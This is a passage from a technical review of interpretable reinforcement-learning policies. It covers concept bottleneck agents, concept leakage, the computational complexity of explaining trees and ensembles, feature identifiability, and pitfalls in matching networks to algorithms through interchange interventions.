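*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) makes the decision readable too. Its agents, called SCoBots, work in three stages. The first lists the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colors. The second uses fixed formulas to compute features from this list, such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one. The third is a decision tree that the VIPER algorithm builds to imitate a small network trained on the same features. In a skiing game, the tree steers right if the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally.

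The second stage directly addresses the problem of non-linear features, because people choose the formulas and know what they mean. Without the formulas, the trees did worse on six of nine Atari games, while the networks did noticeably worse on only one, since a network can compute distances itself.

SCoBots did at least as well as ordinary image-based agents on all nine games, and slightly better on five. But the researchers helped SCoBots by removing inputs they considered unimportant and, in two games, adding rewards for desired behavior. In the skiing game, SCoBots reached human scores with this help but did worse than random play without it. The image-based agents, which never received the extra rewards, also did worse than random play in that game.

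Because the inputs were named, the tree for Pong showed that the agent compared its own paddle's height with the opponent's and largely ignored the ball. Soligo and colleagues later found the same shortcut in their own Pong policy. The correlation between the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball is above 0.99. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible, both the SCoBot and an image-based agent played no better than chance. Heat maps of the image-based agent had not revealed this dependence, since they highlighted both paddles and the ball. The researchers then removed the opponent from the SCoBot's inputs, and the new agent could play whether or not the opponent was visible.

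However, the objects came from the game's memory, not from a neural network processing the screen image. To imitate a real detector, the researchers hid objects 5 per cent of the time and shifted positions by a few pixels. Performance dropped noticeably only in Kangaroo, but they ran this test on the version with a neural network in the third stage. Small errors could affect a tree more, because a one-pixel shift can push a value across a threshold.

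### Features proposed by a vision-language model

People still have to decide which objects and formulas a SCoBot uses. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) hands this job to models that can process both images and text. Its system, iTRACE, has four steps:

1. One model looks at example images and lists the features a player would need. For a skiing game, it chose the skier's position and horizontal speed, the next gate and the closest tree.
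2. Another model writes code that measures these features, using an existing tool that divides an image into objects.
3. A small network learns to reproduce the code's output from 7,000 images.
4. PPO trains a control tree, adapted from Paleja and colleagues' ICCTs, on the network's output.

The models answer each of the first two requests 50 times, and the system keeps the most common result. The system requires no manual labeling. In a skiing game, a grid world and a highway simulator, the tree performed better than an ordinary network given the same features, and nearly as well as one that works directly on the images.

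The third step is for speed. The code takes more than two seconds per image, and the small network is about 20,000 times faster. But a programmer could check the code line by line, which isn't possible with the network. The network matched the code in more than 95 per cent of cases for most of the yes-or-no features, and its errors were small for most of the numerical ones. These figures measure agreement with the code, not with the actual game. If the code mistakes a decoration for the skier, a network that copies it perfectly will also give the decoration's location as "skier position". The paper reports that mistake in some of the labelled example images, but also that the final code worked well despite it.

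### When a name covers more than one thing

A feature can be accurate and still carry information that its name does not cover, which researchers call concept leakage. Suppose a network has to estimate the distance between a paddle and a ball, which is always a whole number of pixels. When the true distance is 15, it outputs 14.9 if the opponent is moving up and 15.1 if the opponent is moving down. The error is a tenth of a pixel, but a tree that tests "distance > 15" would act on the opponent's movement. Ordinary accuracy checks would miss this. In Boxing, for instance, Ye and colleagues count a position as correct if it is within five pixels.

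*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example from image classification, in which a model hides the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the team helps it predict that the person is male. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, states the general condition as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

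Here C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ is the network's output for it, and Y is the answer the model has to predict. I is mutual information, which measures how much information one quantity provides about another. Leakage means the output provides more information about the answer than the concept's true value does. In a policy, the best action would take the place of Y.

Training both parts together encourages leakage, because the network can increase the return by encoding extra useful information in its concepts. LICORICE, SCoBots and iTRACE avoid this by fixing the features before they train the part that chooses actions. But a network trained only on labels can still learn the wrong cue. In Pong, a detector trained to report the ball's height could learn to use the opponent's paddle instead, and its output would almost always match the labels. The tree would then appear to follow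 the ball, and removing "opponent" from its inputs would no longer remove the shortcut.

### Ways to detect leakage

One test for leakage is whether a model exceeds the best accuracy that the true concepts allow. For example, a model that uses only the true concepts cannot tell apart two bird species that share all of them. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy above this limit. The LICORICE experiments include a similar comparison with agents trained on true concepts, but those agents already got the highest possible score in cart-pole and Pong, so the comparison could not have exposed a leaking policy there.

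*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* uses a more sensitive test. It starts with the concepts least related to the answer and trains two simple classifiers, one on the concepts' true values and one on the network's outputs. If the second does better, the outputs must contain information that the true values don't.

Researchers can also estimate mutual information. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports how much more information the outputs carry about the answer than the true concepts do, based on one training run for each type of model. The excess was 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck, 0.098 for a model that represents each concept by a long list of numbers, and 0.002 for an energy-based model, which scores how well concepts and answers fit together. But the energy-based model predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so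 its low excess does not prove that the concepts explain its decisions.

The last test, called an intervention, replaces the network's outputs with the true values. If the decision depends on the concepts alone, correcting them should help. Ye and colleagues added random errors to their concepts and found that correcting the errors one by one restored the return. This confirms that the policy uses its concepts, but it is weaker evidence about whether the policy also uses leaked information, because they measured the gain from a policy they had deliberately damaged.

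### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to round the outputs. In the Pong example, 14.9 and 15.1 would both become 15, which would remove the information about the opponent's movement. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models with "hard" concepts, which reduce each output to yes or no before the decision. Rounding cannot help if the detector has learned the wrong clue, because the rounded output would still be wrong.

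Another strict remedy is to train the decision part only on true concepts, so that it never learns to use anything extra. This can greatly reduce accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete. When Espinosa Zarlenga tested it on photographs of 200 bird species with only 22 concepts, the model got 47.6 per cent right, compared with 73.3 per cent for a model with the same 22 concepts and 500 unnamed outputs.

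The unnamed outputs are themselves a remedy for leakage. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) gives one explanation for leakage: the named concepts don't cover all the information the task requires, so the rest gets encoded in them anyway. Unnamed outputs can carry that information instead. Espinosa Zarlenga also added a training penalty for wrong answers when all the concepts have their true values, which trains the model to use the named outputs where it can. The concepts stayed about as accurate as in the strict model.

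Espinosa Zarlenga argues that such a model is no less interpretable than the strict one. For each species, about 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights were the same in both models. Two training runs of the strict model shared about 4.5, and without the penalty the overlap was only 2.0. But this comparison ignores the other 517 weights, which could together outweigh the top five. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that if the list of concepts is incomplete, even a strict model's predictions cannot be fully explained. An incomplete list cannot fully explain why a bird belongs to its species, but it does fully explain the strict model's decision, which is computed entirely from named concepts. The explanation of the decision matters more to someone checking what a policy will do. Delfosse and colleagues left an unnamed channel out of SCoBots for readability, although an earlier concept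 policy for several agents offers one as an option.

Unnamed outputs can also make corrections harmful. Suppose a policy's "distance" is always five pixels too high near the bottom of the screen, and an unnamed output lets the policy detect these cases and subtract five. If a person corrects the distance, the policy still subtracts five, so the value it uses is five pixels too low. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that the harm from a correction can be arbitrarily large even when a model comes very close to meeting Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for harmless leakage.

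They also measured the problem on the bird photographs, using sets of 50 concepts. Models trained with Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty did better on average once every concept was correct. But people would rarely check all 50, and when the researchers corrected concepts one at a time in random order, in 91 per cent of the sequences the predictions were at some point worse than with no correction. Adding a second penalty, for any single correction that increases the error, reduced this to 51 per cent and cut the average largest increase in error by 93 per cent. Prediction accuracy was 78.1 per cent, compared with 77.9 per cent for a model without either penalty, but the model predicted the concepts slightly less accurately.

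The harm was greater when the list of concepts left out more of what the task required. This suggests a different way to repair policies, by finding the missing quantity and naming it. For example, a Pong policy that needs the ball's speed can subtract two consecutive positions to get it, and then has less need for an unnamed output.

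## How hard it is to explain a combination of simple models

A policy can be hard to explain even if every module is simple and every input has a clear name, because the difficulty may lie in how the modules combine. One measure of this difficulty is how much computation it takes to answer questions about the policy's decisions. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proposed this measure as a formal stand-in for interpretability in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. Under this approach, called computational interpretability, one type of model is more interpretable than another if such questions are computationally easier to answer for it.

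### Two questions about a decision

The first question is which features suffice for a decision, meaning that fixing their values guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. The second question is how few features would have to change to alter the decision. Barceló and colleagues give the example of a journal that rejects papers automatically. "The paper has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points" could be a sufficient reason for a rejection. "Add a better motivation and delete two formulas" could be the smallest change that gets the paper accepted.

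Both questions apply to policies too. In Emunds and colleagues' rules for Seaquest, the submarine surfaces if its oxygen is low or it is full of divers. If its oxygen is low and it has only one diver on board, low oxygen is sufficient for the decision to surface, and refilling the oxygen is the smallest change that would change that decision.

Some questions of this kind are NP-hard. A method that always answered them quickly could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, such as planning the shortest delivery route. "Quickly" here means in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

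Both questions are easy for a linear model. Suppose a model outputs yes if 3a + 2b + c ≥ 4, and all three inputs are 1. Changing a, which has the largest weight, to 0 lowers the sum from 6 to 3 and flips the answer. To find the smallest sufficient set, one fixes the features in order of weight, largest first, until the answer can no longer change. Fixing a is not enough, because the sum could still fall to 3, but fixing a and b keeps it at 5 or more.

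For a decision tree, a computer finds the smallest change by working up from the leaves and recording, at each test, the fewest features that would have to change to reach a different decision. To find out whether a set of features is sufficient, it checks whether their fixed values rule out every leaf with a different decision.

The table shows the results for models with yes-or-no features. The first three columns of results come from Barceló and colleagues, and the last comes from *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025), which studies models that vote.

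| Question | One tree | One linear model | Neural network | Vote among trees or linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features sufficient? | Quick | Quick | Hard | Hard |
| What is the smallest change? | Quick | Quick | Hard | Hard |
| What is the smallest sufficient set? | Hard | Quick | Harder still | Harder still |
| If some features are fixed, how often is the answer yes? | Quick | Hard | Hard | Hard |

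"Harder still" means that even checking a single candidate set is hard. The table supports the common view that trees and linear models are more interpretable than networks, but it doesn't rank trees against linear models, because each is easier than the other for one question.

The smallest sufficient set of features is hard to find even for one tree, but a computer can quickly find a sufficient set from which no feature can be removed, although a different set might be smaller. It starts with all the features and drops each one in turn if the rest are still sufficient. *On Explaining Decision Trees* shows that the path a person reads in a tree can be arbitrarily longer than a set found this way. *Explaining Multivariate Decision Trees* (Carbonnel, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of a tree that outputs yes if x₁ is false, or if x₂ is true and either x₃ is false or x₄ is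 true. When all four are true, the path tests all four, but x₂ and x₄ alone guarantee the answer.

### Votes among small models

A weighted vote of linear classifiers has two levels. The lower level computes several weighted sums and turns each into a yes-or-no vote, and the upper level computes a weighted sum of the votes. Without the yes-or-no step, the two levels would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, as they are in a linear cascade.

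Bassan and colleagues found that using smaller models in an ensemble does not make its majority vote easier to explain. Suppose that each of 100 small trees votes yes when it recognises one combination of three features, such as "a and b are true and c is false". If we add 99 trees that always vote yes, a single yes from the first 100 is enough for a majority, so the ensemble outputs yes exactly when at least one of the 100 combinations is present. A person could easily read any one of these trees, but deciding whether a long list of such combinations covers every possible case is a classic hard problem.

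Reducing the number of trees does help. A computer can try every combination of one leaf from each tree and check whether the leaves are compatible. For a fixed number of trees, every question in the table can therefore be answered in polynomial time, except finding the smallest sufficient set. Three trees with 32 leaves each have 32,768 combinations, but ten such trees have about 10¹⁵. Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are computationally easier to explain than many shallow ones.

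With linear models, just two are enough to make the first two questions hard. Suppose there are four yes-or-no inputs with weights 3, 5, 8 and 13, and a tie counts as yes:

- Model 1 votes yes if the weighted sum is at most 16.5.
- Model 2 votes yes if the weighted sum is at least 17.5.

The policy outputs "no" only if the sum is exactly 17, so it always outputs "yes" if no combination of the four weights adds up to 17. None does, and checking all 16 combinations takes a minute. With 60 inputs there are about 10¹⁸ combinations, and the general problem, called subset sum, is NP-hard.

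However, the hard cases arise only when the weights have many digits. If 60 inputs have whole-number weights below 100, the sum has at most 5,941 possible values, and a computer can quickly list which ones occur. The weights in readable policies usually have two or three digits, so a policy with two linear parts may be easy to check in practice. Rounding the weights helps less when there are many voters, since the trees in the earlier example have no weights to round.

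### Gates that pick one module

The policies in earlier sections mostly use a gate, which picks one module instead of adding up several. This helps if the gate is an ordinary tree that tests one feature at a time. Each leaf fixes the features on its path, leaving a question about a single linear model. A computer can answer that question for each leaf in turn, so checking a sufficient set and finding the smallest change are still quick.

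But a gate that uses a weighted sum can reproduce the vote. In the example with four weights, the gate could pick model 1 if the sum is below 17 and model 2 otherwise. This policy also outputs no only when the sum is exactly 17, so it is just as hard to check when there are many inputs. So a policy that picks one module is easy to explain only if the gate's tests are simple too.

Bassan and colleagues also argue that all their hardness results apply to models that learn how to combine the outputs of other models, provided the top model can compute a majority vote. They include decision trees among the models that can. This is right for two linear models, but a tree that takes a majority of 21 votes needs at least 352,716 leaves, one for each way of choosing 11 yes votes. A tree of readable size cannot compute a majority vote among many small models, so the difficulty that comes from such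 a vote doesn't apply to it.

### Boxes in the space of states

Most control tasks have continuous inputs, and there the shape of each leaf's region matters. In an ordinary tree, each test limits one feature, so the states that reach a leaf form a box, such as "position above −0.4 and velocity below 0". Paleja and colleagues used this to check their control trees. They wanted to answer questions such as whether a car could ever accelerate at more than 5 m/s² when there is a person within five metres. Their method, which they adapted from earlier work on classifiers, finds the smallest disturbance to the inputs that pushes the action out of an allowed range:

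1. It starts at the top of the tree with a box that contains every state, and cuts the box in two at each test until every leaf has its own.
2. For each leaf whose action is outside the allowed range, it measures how far the current state is from the leaf's box along each feature.
3. It picks the closest of these leaves.

The running time is proportional to the number of tests times the number of features, so doubling the size of the tree only doubles the time. Suppose the car in Mountain Car is at position −0.5 with velocity 0.02. To reach the box above, its position has to change by 0.1 and its velocity by 0.02. The disturbance has to be large enough for both changes, so the distance is the larger one, 0.1. Paleja and colleagues' printed formula uses the smaller one instead. This must be a mistake, since it contradicts their own definition, but correcting it does not change the running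 time.

Their proof covers leaves with fixed actions, and they only sketch the extension to linear formulas. The basic calculation is simple because a weighted sum over a box is largest when each input is at one end of its range. In their lunar-lander leaf with the formula 2.1 × angle + 0.2 for the main engine, an angle between −0.1 and 0.1 gives an output between −0.01 and 0.41. Finding the smallest disturbance takes a little more work because it depends on both the box and the formula, but it is still quick.

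A check like this covers one decision at a time. Proving that a lander never crashes would also require tracking how each action changes the next state, as Bastani and colleagues did for their toy version of Pong.

### Flat sides

In an oblique tree, every test compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold, so each leaf's region has flat but possibly slanted sides. Checking whether any state in a given range can reach a leaf means looking for a point that satisfies a list of linear inequalities. This is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even with thousands of inputs.

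Carbonnel and colleagues show that the main step in explaining such a tree is testing whether a path is compatible with a set of fixed feature values. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values rules out every leaf with a different decision, so the amount of computation depends on how hard it is to test one path. Panda and colleagues' lunar-lander tree has 32 leaves and eight features, so finding a sufficient set by dropping features one at a time takes at most 8 × 31 = 248 linear programs. Two of the features only record whether a leg is touching the ground, so a computer may have to try all four combinations of their values. That raises the maximum to 992 linear programs, which is still very little computation.

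The same method works for SMoSE. Each controller acts where its score is higher than those of the other seven. This condition is a set of seven linear inequalities, so a single linear program can determine whether the controller can ever act.

It also works for a short linear cascade. A feature tree of depth 2 followed by a decision tree of depth 3 has 4 × 8 = 32 routes, each with its own flat-sided region. But each additional feature tree of depth 2 multiplies the number of routes by four, and there is probably no general shortcut. A feature tree with one test can act as a ReLU unit, outputting a weighted sum when the sum is positive and zero otherwise, while passing the other features on unchanged. A long enough stack of such trees can therefore reproduce any ReLU network, as long as one input is always 1 to supply the constants. Bassan and colleagues note that deciding whether a ReLU network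 can produce a given output is NP-complete, even with continuous inputs.

Barceló and colleagues found a similar effect of depth in networks. They prove that the smallest change is harder to find in networks with 36 layers than in networks with 6, under a common type of assumption in complexity theory and with limits on the precision of the weights. Their proof does not show such a gap between networks with closer depths, such as 6 and 7 layers.

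### Whether the results for votes extend to continuous inputs

Bassan and colleagues write that their findings extend to real-valued inputs. For trees, they can rely on earlier work such as *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers*, by Huang, Izza and colleagues, which covers features with more than two values. For linear models, they say only that the proofs can be adapted, which does not seem to be true for sufficient sets.

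The proof with two linear models depends on every input being either 0 or 1. If inputs can also take values in between, it is easy to reach a sum of 17, for example by setting the input with weight 13 to 1 and the input with weight 8 to 0.5. More generally, with continuous inputs, a linear program can quickly check whether a set of features is sufficient for two linear models. It holds those features fixed and tests whether the others can make both models vote no.

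How hard it is to find the smallest change that flips the vote depends on how one measures the change. If the measure is the size of the largest disturbance, as in Paleja and colleagues' method, the problem is again a linear program. If the measure is the number of features that change, the problem is still NP-hard, because each feature either changes or doesn't. For example, one can choose the weights of two models so that changing ten features flips the vote only if all ten go to their maximum and their numbers add up to an exact target, which is the subset sum problem again.

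### Curved sides

Quadratic features can bring the difficulty back even for the simplest question, whether any state reaches a leaf. Imagine a square and the circle that passes through its four corners. The corners are the only points of the square that are not inside the circle. With n inputs between 0 and 1, the corresponding test is

(x₁ − ½)² + … + (xₙ − ½)² ≥ n/4

and the only states that pass it are those in which every input is exactly 0 or 1. One quadratic test thus turns continuous inputs into yes-or-no inputs. If two more tests require the weighted sum to be above 16.5 and below 17.5, finding out whether any state reaches the leaf is subset sum, so the question is NP-hard in general.

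The inside of the circle is much easier to handle because it has no dents or separate pieces, and quick methods exist for such regions. But a tree uses both sides of every test, so a tree with a branch for the inside also has one for the outside.

These hard cases need many inputs. The braking rule d < v²/10 has only two, so it is easy to plot. For larger policies, a partial remedy is to treat v² as a separate input u, so that the rule becomes d < u/10, which is linear. If the linear program then finds no solution, no real state can reach the leaf. But any solution it finds may be impossible, such as a speed of 10 with u = 400, because the program does not require u to equal v².

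The table compares the gates from earlier sections when the inputs are continuous.

| Gate | Where one module acts | Work to check whether it can act |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on one feature (Paleja and colleagues) | One box for each leaf | Compare the limits on each feature |
| Tests on weighted sums (Lopez-Miguel and colleagues) | One flat-sided region for each leaf | One linear program for each leaf |
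| Highest linear score (Vincze and colleagues) | One flat-sided region | One linear program |
| Curved tests (Dhebar and colleagues) | Regions with curved sides | NP-hard in general |
| Neural network (Wabartha and Pineau) | Many flat-sided pieces, if it uses ReLU units | NP-hard in general |

### Running time and understanding

All of these results are about how long a computer takes to find an answer, not whether a person understands it. Barceló and colleagues say they do not regard their measure as the definitive notion of interpretability, and they point out that it describes the worst case and depends on which questions one asks.

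The measure can overstate how hard a policy is to explain. A type of policy that is hard to explain in general may include many easy cases, such as a vote among three small trees, which is tedious to read but understandable. The measure can also understate the difficulty because, like a count of leaves or parameters, it ignores what the inputs mean.

An explanation that is quick to compute can also be too long to use. Suppose a linear model has 400 yes-or-no inputs with equal weights and outputs yes when at least 200 of them are true. If all 400 are true, a computer can immediately find the smallest set of inputs whose values guarantee a yes, but that set contains 200 inputs.

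## Why unrestricted non-linear maps weaken an interpretation

A linear cascade can replace one of its features with a mixture of two and still choose the same action in every state. Non-linear features allow far more such replacements, and the new features can be much harder to recognise. Features are identifiable if the data determine them up to harmless changes, such as a different order or different units. If they are not, two networks can fit the same data equally well with different features, so a good fit is no evidence that either set matches the quantities a person has in mind.

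### A rotation that hides the features

Suppose the state of a task consists of two independent standard normal variables, z₁ and z₂. Treat each state as a point in the plane and rotate it around the origin by an angle of πr, where r is its distance from the origin:

- y₁ = z₁ cos(πr) − z₂ sin(πr)
- y₂ = z₁ sin(πr) + z₂ cos(πr)

The joint density of z₁ and z₂ is exp(−r²/2)/(2π), which depends only on r. The points at any given distance from the origin are therefore spread evenly around a circle, and rotating the circle keeps them evenly spread. So y₁ and y₂ are also independent standard normal variables, and the rotation can't be detected from their distribution.

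But each new feature mixes both originals. Here only z₁ changes:

| z₁ | z₂ | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |

The rotation is reversible, so a policy could use either pair of features. A tree might need only the test z₁ > 0 with the original features, but the same boundary is a spiral in the new ones, and an axis-aligned tree would need many small steps to approximate it.

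Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that there are always infinitely many solutions if any mixing function is allowed. Their argument does not depend on normal distributions. For example, a person's weight percentile among people of the same height is independent of height, so height and relative weight are a pair of independent features. Weight and relative height are another such pair, and we cannot tell from the data which pair is the real one.

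Linear mixing of features is easier to undo than non-linear mixing. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain that a rotation is impossible to detect if the features are normally distributed, but that non-normal features remove this ambiguity. Non-normality no longer helps when the maps are non-linear, because a suitable non-linear function can give a feature any distribution.

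*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) extended the argument to methods that try to learn separate, meaningful features without labels. For any set of two or more independent features, another set produces the same data, and changing one original feature changes all the new ones. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that even infinite data would not help tell the two sets apart. The theorem covers arbitrary data, however, so a method can still succeed in practice if its built-in assumptions happen to suit the way the real data arise.

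### Extra information that fixes the features

One remedy is to observe an extra variable along with the data. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) uses a variable such as the time or the recent history. The features must be independent of each other given this variable, and their distributions must change enough with it.

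Suppose the standard deviation of z₁ doubles in the evening while that of z₂ stays the same. The points then form an ellipse instead of a disc, and the rotation twists the ellipse into a spiral, so y₁ and y₂ are no longer independent. A method that requires features to be independent at every time of day would reject y₁ and y₂.

Interventions can also help recover the features. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) summarises results on "perfect" interventions, which set a feature regardless of its usual causes. If the features affect each other linearly and mix linearly in the observations, one such intervention per feature is enough to recover them, and in the worst case it is necessary. A later result allows non-linear mixing, but the features must still affect each other linearly, with normally distributed noise.

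Another condition is sparsity. *World Action Verifier* (2026) relies on an earlier theorem that assumes the observation is a smooth, reversible function of the features and that each feature's next value depends on only a few of the current features and actions. Under these assumptions, the features can be recovered up to their order and a separate rescaling of each.

Such a rescaling does little harm to an axis-aligned tree. If a network outputs the cube of velocity, the test "velocity > 0.5" becomes "output > 0.125", and the tree keeps its shape. The rescaling would affect a linear formula at a leaf more, because the formula would have to undo the cube.

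Mixing features is different, as Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) illustrate in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* with two yes-or-no variables. If these are "the door is open" and "the agent has the key", the first can be replaced with "exactly one of these is true" without losing information. But to find out what the policy would do with the door closed, a reader can no longer set one feature to a fixed value, because the new feature must be "yes" if the agent has the key and "no" otherwise. Zaghw and colleagues prove that the only changes guaranteed to preserve every interpretation of this kind are reversible changes within each concept's own group of features, plus reordering.

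### Whether reinforcement learning supplies it

An agent's data have a time order and include its actions, so they seem well suited to these methods. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, studied what time order alone can do. Their method trains a network to give similar outputs for consecutive observations while keeping the outputs normally distributed overall. They assume that each feature drifts according to

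z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²)·η

where η is fresh standard normal noise. With ρ = 0.9, a linear function of a feature has a correlation of 0.9 from one step to the next. A purely quadratic function has 0.81 and a purely cubic one 0.73. Any non-linear distortion therefore makes consecutive outputs less similar, and training removes it. The method can undo the distance-dependent rotation, which Klindt and colleagues used as a test case.

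The remaining ambiguity is a rotation by one fixed angle, or a reflection. This is much better than a spiral, but a feature might still be 0.6 × position + 0.8 × velocity, so a reader would need an oblique tree or a way to find the right angle. Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds with independent features, steady distributions and additive noise, this guarantee holds only when the features are normally distributed.

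Reinforcement learning often breaks that condition, because a policy that heads for a goal does not visit states in a normal distribution. The method was trained on images of a simulated arm with two joints, and R² measured the linear match between the learned features and the joint angles, with 1 being a perfect match. R² reached 0.95 with data from a random walk, but never exceeded 0.5 with data from a reinforcement-learning policy, which also moved the two joints at different rates.

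Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, added actions. They assume that the next state is Az + Ba plus normal noise, where z is the current state, a is the action, and A and B are fixed matrices. States and actions must be jointly normal, and the observation must be a reversible function of the state. Two conditions then guarantee that a model trained to predict the next state recovers both the state and the effects of actions, up to a fixed rotation:

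- **Predictability.** If λ_min and λ_max are the predictable shares of the variance in the least and most predictable directions, then λ_min must exceed λ_max². Shares of 0.7 and 0.8 qualify, because 0.7 > 0.64. Shares of 0.6 and 0.8 do not, although recovery may still work.
- **Varied actions.** The action must vary in every direction even when the state is the same.

The second condition fails for a policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Suppose the true rule, ignoring noise, is z′ = 0.9z + 0.2a, and the policy always chooses a = −0.5z. The next state is then 0.8z. A model in which actions have no effect and z′ = 0.8z fits the data equally well, so we can't recover the effect of the action from the data, though we may still be able to recover the state.

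Random exploration distinguishes the two models, but it gives only weak evidence when the exploration noise is small. If the noise has standard deviation σ, a model with a prediction error of δ on the policy's own data can have an error of δ/σ² on more varied actions. With σ = 0.1, the second error is 100 times the first.

*From Pixels to Factors* (2025) instead requires that, for each feature, some action changes it independently of the others. Even Mountain Car does not meet this condition, because a push changes the velocity, and the simulator uses the new velocity to update the position in the same step. An agent also can't directly control features such as an opponent's paddle. *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires skills varied enough to cover every direction in the feature space, which training on a single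 task does not ensure.

Reinforcement learning can therefore supply the necessary information if researchers design the exploration to do so, but ordinary training often won't. These guarantees also assume particular training objectives, such as predicting the next state. A policy network trained only to maximize return has no comparable constraint keeping its features separate. Even recovering the features is not always enough. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) gives an example in which features are identifiable up to order and scale, but the accompanying causal model misdescribes the interventions.

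### Matching a network to an algorithm

Instead of training a network to produce identifiable features, researchers can take a finished network and test whether it computes a quantity they have in mind. A common test uses a task with four items. The answer is "yes" if the first pair and the second pair are both equal or both unequal. A natural algorithm compares each pair and then compares the two results. To check whether a network does this, researchers swap one intermediate result between two runs:

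1. They run the network on A, A, B, C. The first pair is equal and the second is not, so the answer is "no".
2. They run it on D, E, F, F, where the first pair is unequal.
3. A reversible map converts the network's activity in each run into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to represent "the first pair is equal". The researchers copy those coordinates from the second run into the first.
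4. They convert the result back into network activity and let the network finish. Both pairs should now count as unequal, so the answer should change to "yes".

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the answer the algorithm predicts. Researchers train the map by gradient descent to maximize this accuracy, then measure it on new examples. Most earlier work allowed only linear maps, such as rotations.

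Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, removed this restriction. They prove that a perfect match between a network and an algorithm always exists under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text or digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
- Every layer has some activity that leads to each possible output.
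- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The network's activity still contains all the information about the input, so a complex enough map can identify the inputs involved in a swap and convert the swapped coordinates into whatever activity produces the predicted answer. The test then attributes the map's computation to the network. Concept leakage can inflate a model's score in a similar way.

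Sutter and colleagues' experiments used reversible neural networks as maps. On the task with four items, a small network with random, untrained weights reached over 80 per cent accuracy, though the task has only two possible answers. They also tested language models on sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". Untrained models reached 100 per cent accuracy. These results go beyond the theorem, because an untrained network does not solve the task.

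The flexible maps also hid a difference between layers. With linear maps, the results of the comparisons were much harder to find in the third layer of the trained network than in the first, but non-linear maps were nearly perfectly accurate in every layer.

Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because some networks probably encode information non-linearly. Linear maps could miss that information, but unrestricted maps can find almost anything. If the map could be arbitrarily complex, a perfect score would not establish that a Mountain Car policy network computes the car's energy.

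The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, not that training can find it. For an algorithm that copies the whole first item before comparing anything, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent even with non-linear maps, probably because the maps were too small.

### Tests on new cases and simpler maps

In the mango task, the map failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in its training. This suggests a stricter standard, which *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends. The paper accepts that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, but such a match explains little unless it helps predict what the network will do in new cases. For example, a child who learns the task with shapes and faces, and really compares each pair, should also manage it with arrows pointing up and down.

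The same standard could apply to policies. A researcher could train the map on slow-moving cars and test it on fast ones. A map that had only memorized its training cases would probably fail, though success would not prove the interpretation.

Another option is to restrict the map. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows only linear maps that never lengthen a vector, so they cannot turn tiny differences into large ones. But in *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) use an example from grammar to show that even a rotation can be misleading.

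Suppose a language model's activity includes two numbers. The first, d, is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", but the model never uses it to choose a verb. The second, s, makes the verb plural if it is above zero, and is −0.5 for both words. Now use the coordinates u = d + s and v = d − s, which amount to a 45-degree rotation apart from their scale:

- "Man" has u = −1.5 and v = −0.5.
- "Woman" has u = 0.5 and v = 1.5.
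- Copying u from "woman" to "man" gives u = 0.5 and v = −0.5, so s = (u − v)/2 = 0.5.

The model now continues "the man" with "are". The map created this connection between gender and verb, but it looks as if the model uses gender to choose between "is" and "are".

Sutter and colleagues found such "parasite features" in real language models, using maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. One seemed to represent carrying the one in two-digit addition. Copying it from 18 + 11 to 27 + 64, for instance, should change the answer from 91 to 81. But when they removed the two directions that the map used, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, so the model hardly needed them. (Networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this is strong evidence but not proof.)

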